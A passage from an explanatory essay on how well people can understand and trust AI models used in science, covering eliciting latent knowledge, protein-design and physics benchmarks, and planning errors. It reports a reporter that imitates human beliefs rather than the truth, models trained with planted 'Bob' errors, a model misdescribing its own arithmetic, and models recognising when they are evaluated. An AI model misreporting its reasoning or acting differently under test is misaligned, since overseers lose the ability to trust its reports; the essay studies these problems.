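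The owners therefore train a second component, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal activity and answer whether the diamond is still there, supplying the correct answer whenever they know it. One possible reporter translates the predictor's own representation of the diamond. Another reports what a person looking at the picture would believe. The two agree in every case that people judge correctly, so more cases of that kind cannot distinguish them, just as more late snapshots could not distinguish the rod's matrices. They disagree when the camera fools people, and nobody can label those cases correctly.

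Training might favour the wrong reporter. If people mislabel 1% of the cases because something fooled them, the translator scores 99% and the imitator scores 100%. The imitator may also be easier to learn if the predictor's concepts are very different from ours, which is one reason the natural abstraction hypothesis matters. Weather forecasting has a mild version of this problem, because weather services can check forecasts against rain gauges. WeatherNext 3's rain forecasts looked much better against the satellite estimates it had trained on than against gauges.

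In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen, Madeline Brumley and colleagues trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the question. A linear probe, fitted to the models' internal activity on questions without Bob, still recovered most of the correct answers when Bob was present. This small test shows that a model's activity can contain an answer that its output contradicts. But the researchers could tell that the probe worked because they had planted the errors and knew the right answers.

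A model's account of its own method can also be wrong even if no one trained it to mislead. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model from Anthropic, added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the size of the sum while another computed its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That method is correct, but the model had not used it. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

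### General models that build their own models

Du calls language models the "scientists" and specialised networks such as GraphCast and AlphaFold the "simulators", and expects that progress will require both. In 2026, general models began doing some of the simulators' work by writing programs.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November, describes an example. To design a small protein that would bind to part of the interleukin-7 receptor, the model proposed how the two proteins might interact, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and amino acids that would support this interaction. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the laboratory results. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of binders for five targets, then specialised models supplied the sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%)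 bound, including at least one for each target.

The paper that introduced RFdiffusion, a specialised diffusion model for protein design, had reported 19%, though the two tests are not a controlled comparison. In a computer benchmark for building proteins around a required piece of structure, 43.7% of designs from an unreleased OpenAI model met the criteria, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion and slightly less for GPT-6.2. In a second set of laboratory tests, models redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibody-like proteins), and 70% of the 182 new sequences bound. This task is easier because it starts from a protein that already works.

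In August, Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reported successful binders for 14 of 15 targets. Between 22% and 35% of the designs bound, depending on the set-up, compared with the 10–15% that Anthropic considers typical. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, none of 90 designs was confirmed to bind maltose-binding protein, which has an unusually smooth surface. Anthropic could not explain why, for another target, the weaker of the two Claude models succeeded and the stronger one failed.

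These designs are partly readable because anyone can rerun the code that produced a shape, change an angle and see what happens, which is not possible with RFdiffusion's internal steps. らぼまる's *OpenAI、GPT-6が専用モデルなしでタンパク質構造と配列を設計できると発表* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the written reasoning and code "suggest" that its models draw on mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. The caution is appropriate because the code shows how the model built a shape, but not why it chose that shape. In the first laboratory test, opaque specialised networks still made the final selection.

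*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test, made up of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, most of which would take a leading specialist about a day or less. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's coding tool Codex, solved 49 of them at an average cost of under $3. It could search the literature and run programs on a small virtual machine. Chandra and colleagues first marked some correct answers wrong because the experts' solutions contained errors.

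In one problem, water or air flows over a flat plate at a Reynolds number of 160,000, and the agent has to find the typical spacing, across the flow, of the first disturbances that develop near the surface. The expected solution is to set up a grid, solve the Navier–Stokes equations step by step and measure the result. So a general model can answer a question about fluids by writing a mechanistic simulation, without having learned an emulator of fluids. But Chandra and colleagues graded only final answers, so the score doesn't show which method the agent used.

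Without web search, Astra still solved 46 problems. Many of them rely on detailed formulas from the literature, so Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised large parts of it. Relying on memory can lead an agent into error, much as limited training data can lead an emulator into error. On a problem about a four-dimensional spacetime, two weaker agents used published formulas that hold only in five dimensions. These agents' mistakes were easy to identify from their work, whereas nobody can identify the step at which a trained emulator put a wave in the wrong place.

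The only problem that no agent solved asks for a differential equation that would produce a given curve. This is equation discovery, the task that SINDy attempts. Most of the other problems start from a known theory and ask for its consequences. One problem is too little evidence to conclude that agents can calculate from laws but not find them, especially since its intended solution depends partly on a play on words in the question.

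Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PHYRD*, tested changed conditions more directly. Five models correctly derived between 31 and 43 of 63 published results. Without tools, they solved between 8 and 32 of 43 problems that modified the theoretical assumptions. Four models completed more of these problems with tools, but conceptual errors and missing arguments persisted. Code can carry out a calculation exactly and still implement the wrong idea. Benchmark scores in this field warrant some caution because *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found that expert regrading exposed broken evaluations and left scores on leading benchmarks close to the maximum.

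Some earlier automated scientists computed directly with the hypotheses they wrote down. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) describes Adam, a robot that his group built to study yeast genes. Adam represented its hypotheses as logical statements, chose experiments that would distinguish between them, ran the experiments and revised each hypothesis's probability. But it was limited to a narrow subject and a language that people had designed for it. A general model can write a program like Adam's for almost any subject, and people can read that program, but the decision to write it comes from a network that they can't read. Canada's hybrid weather model had a similar weakness, because its equations were readable but it drifted cold along with the network that guided it.

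### Checked answers and understanding

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* on 11 September 2026. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems. But they said that the real goal is understanding, that solutions are only a proxy for it, and that the AI companies' race to solve famous problems was harming mathematics.

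People can still study a result after it has been checked. Lei and Ren's long rewriting of part of OpenAI's blowup proof is an early example. Mathematicians have often accepted a first proof that few people could follow and simplified it later. But someone has to do that work, and each result has to get enough attention before many more arrive.

In *Science Needs Scientists*, Georgescu gives a reason to think the work can't be skipped. She follows the philosopher Henk de Regt, who holds that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they have the skills to use it fruitfully. On this view, a machine can deliver an explanation, but people come to understand it only by learning to work with it. A reader of the essay asked why another layer of AI tools couldn't apply the discoveries instead, and what human scientists have that those tools would lack. They may have nothing extra to offer in producing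 further discoveries. But people who have to decide whether to trust an AI system can't rely on another system's understanding without also deciding whether to trust that one.

In mathematics, the program Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions even if nobody understands the proof. Most subjects lack such a check. For example, no comparable program can confirm that a plan for a company or a hospital will turn out well.

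### How far the analogy holds

Weather, fluids and proteins suited learned prediction. Physicists knew many of the governing equations, which supplied training data and gave people something to test the networks against. The targets were clear, and there were plenty of examples. Neuroscience had fewer of these advantages, so its models are harder to compare. Much of what people would ask of an advanced AI, such as predicting the effects of a new law, seems closer to neuroscience than to weather forecasting.

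Battleday and Gershman show how much of the scientific work people can do when they set a program's target. In the 1980s, a program called STAHLp "rediscovered" oxygen from two statements about mercury and its ore-like residue. But its programmers had already chosen those statements from a mass of conflicting observations and expressed them in modern terms. Lavoisier had to decide that air could take part in chemical reactions, and therefore that chemists should weigh it. Battleday and Gershman wrote in 2024, and agents now choose their own methods and write their own programs. But Chandra and colleagues report, from experience rather than measurement, that agents still lack a physicist's "taste" in problems and are poor at switching to a simpler but equally interesting one.

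Planning also differs from prediction because a forecaster doesn't choose the weather, while a planner searches for actions that a model rates highly, and some of those ratings will be high by mistake. A model that is accurate on ordinary cases can therefore be much less accurate on the plans it recommends. Suppose 1,000 plans have true values that follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the model's errors independently follow the same curve. The plan with the highest predicted value will, on average, be rated about 4.6 but have a true value of only about 2.3. Protein designers see this effect in the laboratory. All 322 designs in OpenAI's first test had looked promising enough to make, but 287 showed no sign of binding.

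Unlike a fixed physical system, an AI may also make different choices because it is being studied. King observes that the physical world does not try to deceive the scientists who study it. Looking for GraphCast's cyclone feature did not change the feature. But the text a language model receives may reveal that it is being tested. Joe Needham, Giles Edkins and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that leading models could distinguish records of tests from records of real use far better than chance. Developers also keep retraining their models, so a concept found in one version may be missing from the next.

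Models that work differently inside can perform equally well on familiar cases, as the rod's late snapshots, the lobster circuits and the two reporters in the vault show. This problem can arise whenever a model is fitted to data, whether or not the subject is physical, so it applies to an AI's plans as much as to its forecasts. Changing something and watching the response is still a good way to tell such models apart. Researchers can alter one assumption in a program that an agent has written, or edit the agent's written reasoning, and see whether the conclusion changes as it should. If the model may recognise tests, they have to make the altered case look ordinary.

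The contrast between weather forecasts and climate projections also applies to AI. A company can rely on an AI agent it only partly understands, as a weather service relies on its model, if the agent does thousands of similar tasks and someone checks the results soon afterwards. A plan that will be carried out once, over many years, is more like a climate projection. Nobody can first build up a record of how such plans turn out, so trust in one has to depend much more on whether people can follow the reasons for it.
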